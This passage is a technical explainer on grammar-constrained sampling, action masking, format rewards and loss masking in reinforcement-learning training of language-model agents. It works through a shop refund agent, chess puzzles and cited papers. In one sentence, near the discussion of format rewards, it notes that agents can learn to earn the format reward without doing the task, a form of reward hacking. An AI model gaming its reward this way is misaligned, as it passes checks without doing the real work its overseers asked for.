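| Ratio before the first update on a batch | 1 | Below 1, the trainer lacks the mask. Above 1, the stored probability does. |
| Share of clipped tokens, by sign of the advantage | Small and similar for both signs | A large difference suggests mismatched masks. |
| Legal mass, separately for successful and failed rollouts | Similar trends in comparable states | A fall only after failures suggests naive masking. |
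| Gradient on illegal logits | 0 | The loss or the entropy bonus uses unmasked probabilities. |
| Drawn tokens outside the trainer's mask | 0 | The trainer rebuilt the mask from changed data or rounded logits. |
| Mean absolute log-ratio and largest token-level KL | Low and stable | Old rollouts, engine differences or too large a learning rate. |
| Average advantage per token | Close to 0 | Failed rollouts are longer, or the loss leaves some rollouts out. |
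| Entropy over legal actions, with their number | No sudden jump or collapse | Drift, a poorly chosen entropy bonus or a changed mask. |

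## Grammar-constrained sampling during language-model training

A token mask permits any token that can still lead to a legal call, even if the model would almost certainly follow it with something illegal. Masking token by token therefore produces a different distribution of calls than sampling without a mask and discarding the illegal ones. This affects which rollouts the agent learns from during training and how the update should use them.

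### Masking tokens and conditioning on a legal call

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp mistypes the order number as 4471. The mask allows only the customer's two real orders, 4417 and 4309. The model has a 0.9 probability of starting its call with `refund`, but it would then nearly always copy the mistyped number, so only 1% of those continuations are legal. It has a 0.1 probability of starting with `search`, and 90% of those continuations are legal. The rest begin with a filter that the shop's search doesn't support.

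Either name can begin a legal call, so the token mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. The agent still picks `refund` 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to name one of the two real orders. Global conditioning instead weights each name's probability by the share of its continuations that are legal.

| First choice | Probability | Legal continuations | Product | Chosen with a token mask | Chosen with global conditioning |
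|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 90% | 9.1% |
| `search` | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 10% | 90.9% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.099.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the share of legal continuations the expected future grammaticality, *c*. It is the probability that the model would finish a legal output if it continued from this point without a mask. The conditioned probability of the next token is then:

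$$Q(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;c(x_{<i}x_i)}{\sum_t P(t\mid x_{<i})\;c(x_{<i}t)}$$

Here *P* is the unmasked model, *x* with the subscript < *i* is the text so far, and the sum runs over all tokens *t*. A token mask uses the same formula but replaces *c* with 1 wherever *c* is above zero. The two methods agree when, at every step, all permitted tokens have the same *c*.

Park and colleagues demonstrate the distortion with a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight language model, for a binary string that ends in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without a mask but only 30% of the time with one, because if its first digit was 0, the mask allowed only 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the case where every digit is equally likely. Masking gives 00000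 a probability of 1/2, although it is one of 17 equally likely legal strings and should get 1/17.

Computing *c* exactly is impractical. A program can handle a grammar's small rules separately, but the network's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so the program would have to sum over every possible continuation.

Global conditioning preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to legal calls, and these can favor the wrong call. The customer did mean order 4417, so a forced refund may be correct. But the model put its probability on an order number that doesn't exist, which is a good reason to search before paying the refund.

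### How the sampling method changes the update

The policy gradient in the previous section is correct for a token mask despite this distortion. If searching first earns a higher reward, training will make `refund` less likely as the first choice. But the agent has to try `search` to learn this, and all eight rollouts in a group will start with `refund` 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Such a group provides no evidence that searching would have been better.

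The sampling method also determines which probabilities the update should use. Global conditioning divides the probability of every legal call by the same number, the model's total probability of writing a legal call for this prompt (0.099 in the example). RLOO advantages sum to zero within a group, so the gradient of this shared divisor cancels and unmasked probabilities give the correct update.

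A token mask instead divides a sequence's probability by the product of the legal probability masses at each token, which is 0.01 for a refund and 0.9 for a search. This divisor differs between rollouts, so it doesn't cancel, and an update computed from unmasked probabilities still contains the log *Z* term of naive masking.

### Corrections and their cost

Rejection sampling gives exact results. The model generates calls without a mask, and a program discards the illegal ones. The average number of attempts per legal call is one divided by the total probability of legal calls, or about ten in the example. If 82% of an agent's calls are already legal, the average is only 1.2, so such an agent may not need a more elaborate method.

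When legal calls are rarer, the sampler can keep the token mask and correct the result by weighting the outputs. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the right weight for an output is the product of the legal masses at each step, which the sampler already computes. Of ten rollouts in the example, about nine are refunds with a weight of 0.01 each and one is a search with a weight of 0.9. The refunds then hold 0.09 of the total weight of 0.99, or 9.1%, the same share as under global conditioning.

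Sequential Monte Carlo applies these weights while the model is still writing. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models. The program runs several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token under the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the legal mass at that step.
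3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

Resampling can only copy existing particles. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none starts with `search`, which leaves only refunds to copy. If one does start with `search`, most of the new set will be copies of it. This duplication is a drawback for training because RLOO and GRPO learn by comparing different rollouts, and the leave-one-out baseline assumes independent rollouts.

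Loula and colleagues tested their method on database queries, planning goals, molecules and data-science code. The token mask alone improved results in all three tasks that used one. Adding the weights helped further in most comparisons, but only modestly. Checks that a mask can't perform, such as running partial code, helped more. The modest gain from the weights suggests that the distortion is often mild in practice, though small examples can make it look severe.

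Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), reuses earlier samples for the same prompt. It starts as an ordinary token mask, with the estimate *c* = 1 for every permitted token. After one `refund` sample, ASAp has recorded that the mask removed 99% of the probability at the order number, so the estimate for `refund` falls to 0.01. The next sample has an 8% chance of starting with `refund` (0.009 / 0.109). Once the agent has tried `search`, the estimate for `search` falls to 0.9 and the first choice has exactly its conditioned probability.

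ASAp's estimates never fall below the true *c*, and they approach it as samples accumulate. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can avoid an error only after sampling it, so it is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many different errors. During training, every update also changes the model's probabilities, which makes the stored estimates out of date.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) is about Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a complete output. According to *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025), this method can converge quickly on structured tasks, while sequential Monte Carlo makes better use of parallel hardware but needs more memory.

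A sampler that makes better first choices needs fewer particles. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to improve these choices. One is a stricter mask that permits a token only if the output can still reach a legal ending within the token budget. In a function-calling test with four particles, 4.7% of JSON outputs broke the format with an ordinary mask, compared with none with the stricter mask.

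They also train a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, to imitate the language model. Unlike a neural network, it lets a program efficiently add up the probabilities of all legal continuations. The sampler uses this total to favour tokens likely to lead to a legal output, so in the shop it would make `refund` less likely at the first token.

With Llama-3.1-8B and 16 particles, this raised function-calling accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%. On database queries, it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight particles but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with one, because there was no resampling to correct the hidden Markov model's errors.

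Özgü and colleagues estimate *c* with an even smaller model, SHIM. The masking engine already tracks its position in the grammar, and SHIM uses that position and the candidate token to predict whether the finished output will be legal. For each grammar, the researchers collected 1,000 unmasked outputs and labelled each by whether it parsed. The sampler adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each permitted token. The versions that use the grammar position came four to five times closer to global conditioning than masking did, as measured by KL divergence.

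| Method | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 1.08× | No mask |
| Mask with a token budget | 1.10× | No mask |
| Hidden Markov model | 3.1× to 10.2×, plus about 2 to 5 GPU-hours of preparation | No mask |
| SHIM | Up to 1.25×, plus minutes of preparation | Token mask |
| ASAp | Up to 20× | Token mask |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles | About 10× as much generation | One masked output |

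All of these experiments leave the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning would change it, so a hidden Markov model or SHIM fitted at the start would gradually stop matching the policy. SHIM takes little enough compute to refit occasionally.

The trainer would also need the corrected probabilities, because the agent sampled from them. With SHIM, the sampler can save them for each token. With sequential Monte Carlo, the chance of obtaining an output also depends on the other particles and the resampling, so it is not a simple product of token probabilities.

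### GrammarRL

GrammarRL uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write well under a mask, so that it needs no search or resampling afterwards. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, train it without labelled answers:

1. For each input, the policy writes three outputs under the grammar mask. Beam search, which extends the three most probable partial outputs in parallel, adds its best complete output as a fourth.
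2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse reward measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output. Each is rescaled to a similar spread, and both have equal weight.
3. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three outputs from each output's reward.
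4. The trainer updates LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen model, and computes the loss from unmasked probabilities.

At test time the model still uses the mask, but with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable permitted token at every step.

One task translates English into gloss, a written notation for sign language. In one example, greedy decoding on the untrained model starts with `THE`, which has a probability of 0.82. Once `THE` is chosen, the grammar accepts only glosses that begin with those letters, so the model has to finish `THEREFORE-DESC` through tokens to which it assigns almost no probability. This is the same problem as the forced refund for order 4417. The trained model avoids this problem.

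Tuccio and colleagues use unmasked probabilities because masking can make an unlikely output look likely. After `THE`, the few permitted tokens share all the probability, so the masked score of `THEREFORE-DESC` is high even though its unmasked probability is low.

This is a good argument for using unmasked probabilities in the reward. The unmasked log-probability of a legal output equals its masked log-probability plus the sum, over all steps, of the log of the total probability on legal tokens. The direct reward includes this sum, which a token mask removes. The argument is weaker for the policy's own loss, because the rollouts come from the masked policy, and computing their gradient with unmasked probabilities is naive masking.

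The extra log *Z* term may help by raising the legal mass after good outputs, or hurt by lowering it after bad ones. Tuccio and colleagues don't compare the two versions of the loss, so their results don't show which effect was stronger. Using the beam-search output also departs from the policy gradient, which assumes the agent sampled every rollout.

The paper also adds a penalty of 0.02 times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the output, intended to keep the policy close to the frozen model. If the code differentiates this formula as written, the frozen model's term is constant and drops out of the gradient. The remaining term lowers the probability of every sampled output equally, regardless of how likely the frozen model considers it. Averaged over masked samples, this slightly lowers the total probability the policy assigns to legal outputs. Subtracting the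 penalty from the reward would avoid the problem.

Besides gloss translation, the experiments include classifying scientific abstracts (Web of Science) and extracting names from sentences (CoNLL). The table gives BLEU scores for gloss translation and F1 scores for the other two tasks. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and F1 combines precision and recall. Both range from 0 to 1.

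| Task | Llama model | Greedy, untrained | Beam search, untrained | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Gloss | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Gloss | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Web of Science | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Web of Science | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Web of Science | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| CoNLL | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
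| CoNLL | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| CoNLL | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding in all nine cases, by an average of 0.098. On CoNLL, beam search with the untrained model beat GrammarRL at every model size, and the gap was largest at 8B. Beam search on the trained 8B model raised its CoNLL score only to 0.801.

The researchers also compared the 1B model with methods that generate ten outputs per input. On gloss, GrammarRL scored 0.554 and the best of these methods scored 0.346. On Web of Science, weighted sampling that also used the reverse score reached 0.442, while GrammarRL scored 0.400. On CoNLL, sequential Monte Carlo with hand-written checks scored 0.578 and GrammarRL scored 0.577.

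On gloss, adding the legal-mass weights to the reverse score lowered the result from 0.346 to 0.302. Sampling closer to the model's distribution doesn't help much when that distribution is poor.

More search during training had mixed effects on the 1B model's gloss score. Widening the beam from three to ten lowered the score from 0.570 to 0.470, while increasing the sampled outputs from three to nine raised it to 0.589.

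Each configuration was trained only once, and the reported spread comes from drawing ten different test sets, so it does not measure how much results would vary between training runs. The experiments also did not include a comparison with unmasked rollouts under the same rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mask. A new grammar requires new training, and one run took roughly 5 to 18 hours on an H100 GPU.

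All three tasks require a single structured output, so the model doesn't call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. For the shop agent, GrammarRL is good evidence that a small model can adapt to a fixed format, but it doesn't show that masked rollouts improve a whole conversation.

### Reason first, then mask the call

If a model can reason in text before it acts, the mask should apply only inside the tool call, as XGrammar-2 allows. The shop agent can then work out that only one lamp was broken before it has to write a legal amount.

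The concern that formats harm reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that models did worse on reasoning problems under stricter format rules, while classification often suffered less or even improved. But some of the JSON answers put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, and this order, rather than JSON itself, made the model answer before it had reasoned.

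The company dottxt, which develops Outlines, disputed the result in *Say What You Mean* (2024). It reran the reasoning tasks with one of the same models and better-matched prompts, and structured output did at least as well as free text. The company sells structured generation, so it has an interest in this result, but its criticism of the prompts is reasonable.

*CRANE* (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, switches between unconstrained reasoning and constrained output. It improved accuracy on symbolic reasoning problems by up to 10 percentage points over both fully constrained and unconstrained generation. This result supports constraining only the part of the output that a program will read.

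More recent results fit the same explanation. The trade-inquiry agent described earlier called its tools again once the schema applied only to the final answer. Loula and colleagues found that grammar masks improved results on tasks where the model writes the structured output directly. There is strong evidence that a mask does harm when it blocks a step the model needs, but only weak evidence that JSON itself makes models reason worse. None of these studies trained a reasoning agent with and without a mask, so the effect could differ after training.

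If a schema has to cover the whole response, a free-text `reason` field placed before the other fields lets the model generate reasoning before it fills them in. The mask permits almost any text in that field.

Zhang and colleagues measure the freedom a mask leaves by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A forced token counts as 0 bits, a choice between two single-token order numbers as 1 bit, and a free token from a vocabulary of 151,000 as about 17 bits. A short piece of reasoning therefore has far more freedom than the whole refund call after it.

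This measure doesn't account for the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, so it should be logged with the legal mass. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a loose grammar permitted 32,451 tokens at the start of a variable name, and the model still used a variable that didn't exist.

Starting the mask at the call also simplifies training. The legal mass is 1 throughout the reasoning, so the sampler and trainer use the same token probabilities there without storing any masks. A low legal mass inside the call can indicate that the action doesn't match the reasoning. For example, the agent may reason that the customer should get $140 when the mask permits at most $100. If the smaller refund earns a good reward, training also reinforces the faulty reasoning that preceded it.

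### Sampler support in TRL and verl

TRL and verl are two widely used open-source libraries for training language models with reinforcement learning. Both can generate rollouts with a separate inference engine. TRL works with vLLM, and verl works with vLLM or SGLang. Özgü and colleagues note that XGrammar is available in both engines and Outlines in SGLang, so the engines can already apply a mask when they sample tokens.

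The training library also has to pass the right grammar with each prompt. In 2025, TRL's GRPO trainer gained a setting that passes a regular expression to vLLM. One fixed expression is enough for a flat schema, but not for a list of order numbers that changes with every customer. If the allowed values change between requests, a developer may have to write a custom rollout function that builds the constraint for each request.

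By default, TRL's standard GRPO trainer and verl do not correct even for truncated sampling, so turning on a grammar in the sampler can produce naive masking without warning.

A simple test checks both the sampler and the trainer. The developer sets a grammar that permits exactly one call and runs a few rollouts. If any rollout lacks that call, the sampler is ignoring the grammar. In the trainer, every token in the call should have a masked probability of 1, and the policy gradient on those tokens should be zero. If the gradient isn't zero, the trainer is using unmasked probabilities.

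### Keeping the sampled tokens

When the model writes a tool call, the training program turns its tokens into text, parses the text and runs the tool. If the program then adds the parsed call to a list of messages and converts the whole conversation back into tokens for the next turn, the new tokens can differ from the ones the model sampled, even when the text is identical.

For example, the model might write the amount 70 as `7` and then `0`, while the tokenizer encodes the same text as the single token `70`. The trainer would then compute the probability of a token the agent never chose. Every later token would also shift one position earlier, so the closing brace would line up with the mask saved for the second digit. That mask allows a brace, because $7 is a possible refund, so a check for illegal tokens wouldn't catch the mistake.

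Parsing can also change spacing, the order of arguments and how a program writes true and false, according to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026). These changes can cause occasional jumps in the loss and, eventually, a crash when two lists no longer match in length.

Hugging Face's solution is never to re-encode tokens that the program has decoded. The program keeps one running list of tokens and uses the parsed call only to decide which tool to run:

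1. Add the sampled tokens to the list exactly as they are, along with their log-probabilities and masks, and include them in the loss.
2. Parse a copy of the text and run the tool.
3. Convert only the tool's response into tokens, add them to the list, and exclude them from the loss because the model didn't write them.
4. Let the model continue from the complete list.

In step 3, the program must add the special markers that each model expects around a tool response. It can format a dummy conversation with and without the response, then take the extra tokens at the end. This works only if adding a tool response leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. The exception, Qwen3, inserted an empty reasoning block before the last call and removed it once a response followed. Changing one line of its template fixed this.

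Some services accept only messages, not tokens. With these services, the program needs code for each model family that converts between messages and tokens and checks that earlier tokens stay the same.

Agents that edit their own history cause a more serious problem. For example, a long customer conversation may exceed the model's context limit, so the program replaces the early turns with a summary. Later tokens then follow text the model never produced in that form. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and training only on what the model wrote afterwards. If the program summarises often, most of the rollout's tokens no longer contribute to training.

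## Teaching legality without masking the sampler

A developer can also teach an agent the rules without masking its sampler. The prompt can list the legal actions, the reward can include points for valid format, or the trainer can exclude malformed output from the loss. In all three cases the model samples tokens from its unmasked probabilities, so the trainer doesn't need stored masks to match the sampler. The agent can still choose illegal actions, so the validation code has to stay.

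### Legal moves in the prompt

Chess is a convenient test because a program can list every legal move and a chess engine can score each one. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to choose moves in chess puzzles. Each prompt contained the position, written as a line of text, and the legal moves. They used GRPO on 19,200 positions and compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the probability of winning after the move.

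*VAM*, which builds on this work, describes the legal-move list as important for learning. A test by Hwang and colleagues suggests why. They gave six models without chess training a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0%. The test is strict because the model has to write out the whole board, but a model that loses track of the pieces will also struggle to work out which moves are legal.

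The list of legal moves doesn't help a model choose among them. With the list and the dense reward, accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800. With the sparse reward, two of the three models failed to learn at all. When the researchers asked untrained models to pick the better of two moves, the versions tuned to follow instructions scored 52% to 54%, about the same as guessing.

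A list of legal moves can also reveal more than legality. Hwang and colleagues wrote moves in standard chess notation, which marks a check with `+` and a checkmate with `#`, so a model can find a winning move by looking for `#`. *VAM* avoids this by naming only the starting and ending squares, as in `e2e4`.

### Verbalized Action Masking

GRPO can't learn that an action is better if no rollout in the group tries it, as when all eight rollouts for the mistyped order number started with a refund. To address this, *VAM* proposes Verbalized Action Masking, which lists the allowed actions in the prompt and shortens the list when the model keeps missing the best one.

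Formally, the state becomes a pair (*s*, *M*), where *s* is the chess position and *M* is the list of allowed moves. The reward is:

$$\tilde R\big((s,M),a\big)=\begin{cases}R(s,a) & \text{if } a\in M\\ -c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward and *c* is a fixed penalty. A move outside the list also ends the rollout, and output that the parser can't read counts as outside the list. The list can be shorter than the full set of legal moves, and the pruning procedure uses this:

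1. A chess engine scores every legal move. The move with the highest score is the target.
2. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and the model writes eight answers.
3. If one of the answers is the target, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, the program removes every allowed move that the model chose and repeats the second step with the shorter list, for up to four rounds in total.
5. GRPO treats each round as a separate group with its own average reward.

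For example, suppose White has a king on h1, a knight on h6 and pawns on g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a rook on g8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White has nine legal moves. Moving the knight to f7 is checkmate, because Black's own pieces block the king's escape. Suppose the engine scores this move 1, capturing the rook 0.5, the two knight retreats 0.2 each, and the other five moves 0 because they lose the knight. The penalty is 1.

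| Round | Allowed moves | Eight answers, with rewards | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine | Five `h6g8` (0.5), two `h6f5` (0.2), one unreadable (−1) | Remove `h6g8` and `h6f5` |
| 2 | The other seven | Five `h6g4` (0.2), one `h2h3` (0), one `h6g8` (−1), one `h6f7` (1) | Stop, because `h6f7` is the target |

In the first round the average reward is about 0.24, so capturing the rook has an advantage of +0.26 and the update makes it more likely. Plain GRPO would stop after this round. In the second round the average is 0.125 and the checkmate has an advantage of +0.875. Both advantages are calculated before GRPO divides by the spread. The second round penalizes the capture, although it is legal in chess, because it is no longer on the list, so the penalty teaches the model to follow the list, which is a different skill from knowing the rules.

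The shorter list makes the model more likely to find the checkmate. If the model gives the checkmate a probability of 1%, a group of eight answers includes it 8% of the time. Suppose the two moves removed after the first round held 90% of the probability. If the remaining moves keep their relative probabilities, the checkmate's probability rises to 10%, and the next group includes it 57% of the time. The 57% is a rough estimate because a prompt, unlike a logit mask, can't guarantee that those proportions stay the same.

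Sampling stays on-policy because each answer comes from the same policy that the trainer updates. The list is part of the prompt, so the stored probability of every token is correct for that prompt. The trainer keeps every group, including those that missed the target, so pruning doesn't bias the average update for a given prompt. Pruning does change which prompts the model trains on, because difficult positions produce more groups. The model must also transfer what it learns from a shortened list to the full list it will see later.

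Pruning requires a finite list of actions and an evaluator that can identify the best one. In the shop, the program could list the tools and the customer's orders but not every possible final reply. It would also need a reliable score for every refund amount. If the evaluator wrongly gave a $100 refund for the lamp the highest score, pruning would remove the correct $70 refund as soon as the model tried it, and sampling would continue until the model chose $100. *VAM* acknowledges that large action spaces would need a program that proposes candidates, and that weaker evaluators could only approximate the scores.

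### Results on puzzles and full games

The experiments trained the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on a fixed set of 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 held-out puzzles. The prompts for the plain GRPO agents also listed the legal moves, so the comparison tests the effect of pruning rather than the effect of the list. Pruning raised puzzle accuracy for both model sizes with the same number of rollouts, and the 3B model with pruning beat the 7B model with plain GRPO.

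A supervised baseline in the same paper shows how much room there was for better exploration. The researchers sampled eight answers for each of the 100,000 positions and kept those that matched the solution, which were 5.7% of the 3B model's answers and 8.9% of the 7B model's. At 5.7%, at least 62% of groups of eight would contain no solution, though the share may differ in training, where sampling was more random. Both reinforcement-learning methods beat supervised training that used the matching answers.

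The models also played full games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at its lowest skill level. A deeper Stockfish search measured their average loss per move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The agents with pruning lost less per move than the plain GRPO agents at both model sizes.

The full-game result is weaker evidence for pruning. The training settings list a Stockfish opponent only for the agents with pruning, which learned from positions in their own games. *VAM* also found that training on such positions improves full-game play, while the fixed set gives better puzzle accuracy, so the gain in full games could come from the positions as well as from pruning. The puzzle comparison avoids this problem because both methods used the fixed set. Its smaller flaw is that the prompt for pruning included extra advice on how to analyse a position.

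### Points for nearly valid output

When there are too many actions to list, the trainer can reward the model for following the format. The simplest reward gives 1 for valid output and 0 for anything else. If every rollout in a group is invalid, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A graded reward gives partial credit, so invalid attempts that are closer to the format still score higher than the rest.

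The table compares the two for four failed refund calls. The graded scores are invented, and each call's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three scores.

| Call | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closing brace is missing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.53 |
| The amount is `"seventy"` | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| The tool name is wrong and the order number is missing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.27 |
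| The output is an apology in plain text | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested a graded reward on about 40,000 JSON schemas from public sources. The schemas are nested nearly 17 levels deep on average. A validator computes the share of tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and pads it so that it can check the rest. Training combines the validator's scores with those of a learned reward model.

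In a short ablation with Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers started from reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward and added one component at a time.

| Training on 10,000 samples | Valid outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 28.51% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 31.15% |
| With the graded validator added | 35.59% |
| With reasoning comments added | 44.89% |

The graded validator added 4.4 points, while the reasoning comments added 13.7. The model writes a comment before each field, and the validator ignores it. Before `amount`, for example, the shop agent could write that only one of two $70 lamps was broken. The gain from the comments fits the earlier evidence that a model should be able to reason before it fills in a field.

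Longer training gave larger gains. The table also includes the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. The table's last column shows how often the model correctly made no call when no tool was relevant.

| Model | Training | Valid outputs on the schemas | Tool-call benchmark, overall | No call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 28.51% | 35.72% | 73.26% |
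| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 56.48% | 64.10% | 47.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 57.00% | 45.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 36.45% | 24.08% | 60.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 60.59% | 52.69% | 25.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 79.67% | 70.10% | 65.71% |

Reinforcement learning produced the most valid output at both sizes, but better format didn't always mean better tool use. On the tool-call benchmark, it scored higher than supervised training for the 8B model and lower for the 3B model. The untrained models look cautious in the last column largely because they had trouble writing valid calls. After supervised training, the 8B model made a call in about three-quarters of the cases where it shouldn't have. A shop should therefore check that the agent declines requests it shouldn't fulfill, such as a refund for another shop's order, as well as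 that it writes valid JSON.

### Rewards with several parts

Another way to give partial credit is to add up several simple checks. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write recipes as JSON, using a reward with five parts:

- 1 point if the output contains all the required keys
- 1 point if it parses as JSON
- up to 0.4 points for the expected Markdown formatting around the JSON
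- up to 0.5 points for overlap with the reference recipe
- a penalty of 0.01 if the length is outside the permitted range

Hu and Wu also removed the format-related parts one at a time. In the paper, structural accuracy measures whether the output has the required structure.

| Reward | Output parses as JSON | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| Without the parsing check | 68.3% | 85.2% |
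| Without the required-keys check | 90.5% | 45.6% |
| Without the Markdown check | 88.2% | 87.1% |

Each check mainly improved the property it measured. Without the required-keys check, the model still wrote JSON that parsed, but often left out fields such as the cooking steps. In the shop, a reward for valid JSON alone could similarly produce refund calls without an order number. Hu and Wu didn't test an all-or-nothing reward, so the ablation doesn't show that partial credit works better.

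They report that the model learned to write valid JSON in roughly the first 100 steps, and that the content improved more gradually afterwards. They suggest that the format checks dominate the gradient early on, but didn't measure this. GRPO's baseline could explain part of the change more simply. Once every output in a group passes the format checks, they all get the same points for format, which cancel when the trainer subtracts the average, leaving only differences in content and length.

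The trained model still produced unparseable JSON 7.9% of the time, while Outlines always produced valid JSON. Hu and Wu found that Outlines ran at about one-sixth the speed of ordinary generation, a much larger slowdown than the 5% and 21% in the batch measurements described earlier. The difference probably reflects their particular setup. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, it reports results for PPO with LoRA but later lists that baseline as missing, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution.

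A format reward raises the probability that the policy gives to legal actions, and a mask can then remove the few remaining errors without changing the policy much. However, agents can learn to earn the format reward without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

### Text that the model didn't write

A loss mask can exclude three kinds of text from training: tool responses, rollouts with a turn that contains no usable action, and answers cut off at the length limit. Tool responses have to be excluded because the model didn't write them.

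Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, give the usual formula, which for one rollout is:

$$\frac{\sum_t m_t\,L_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here *Lₜ* is the training objective for token *t*, and *mₜ* is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. The denominator counts only the model's tokens, so a long search result doesn't weaken the update for the short refund call after it.

The model can also invent a tool response, such as a search result after its search call, and that text would count as the model's own. Xue and colleagues prevent this by stopping generation as soon as a call is complete and inserting the real response.

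### Turns without a usable action

Xue and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in several turns with a Python interpreter. They call a turn void if it contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, usually because the model stopped too early or started repeating itself. Their method excludes a whole rollout from the loss if any of its turns is void.

They give two reasons for this. First, interpreter output can look very different from the text the model learned from, so the model starts to write improbable tokens, and these produce large gradients. The size of the gradient on the logits contains this factor:

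$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

Here *P(c)* is the probability of the token the model drew, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the factor is about 0.014 when the model draws the first and 1.4 when it draws the second, about 100 times as large. PPO's clipping also places no upper limit on the probability ratio when the advantage is negative.

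Second, GRPO uses one advantage for the whole rollout, so a failure in the fourth turn also penalizes the correct work in the first three. This can push the model towards answering in a single turn.

The table compares treatments for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems. Because training was unstable, the scores for the alternatives are the highest each reached within 1,000 steps.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
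|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Leave out tokens with the highest probability ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout in the loss | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out every rollout with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The most useful comparison is the fourth row, where generation ends at a void turn but the failed rollout stays in the loss. This recovers little of the gain. The filter on probability ratios resembles loss masks for stale samples, which leave out tokens because the policy has changed since it generated them, even if they form a legal call.

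Xue and colleagues warn that void turns may not be a good signal for other kinds of tasks. If the shop allowed its agent to ask the customer a question in plain text, a rule based only on tool calls would discard useful conversations. The definition of a void turn has to exclude turns with any output that can move the task forward.

### When failures go unpunished

Leaving failures out of the loss can make them more common. Suppose the shop agent makes the right refund with a probability of 0.2, a wrong one with 0.5 and a malformed call with 0.3. The right refund earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The trainer can handle the malformed calls in three ways:

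| Treatment of malformed calls | Advantage: right refund | Advantage: wrong refund | Advantage: malformed call | Initial change in the probability of a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the loss | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.007 |
| Count them in the average reward, then leave them out | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.007 |
| Leave them out of the average reward and the loss | +0.71 | −0.29 | 0 | +0.013 |

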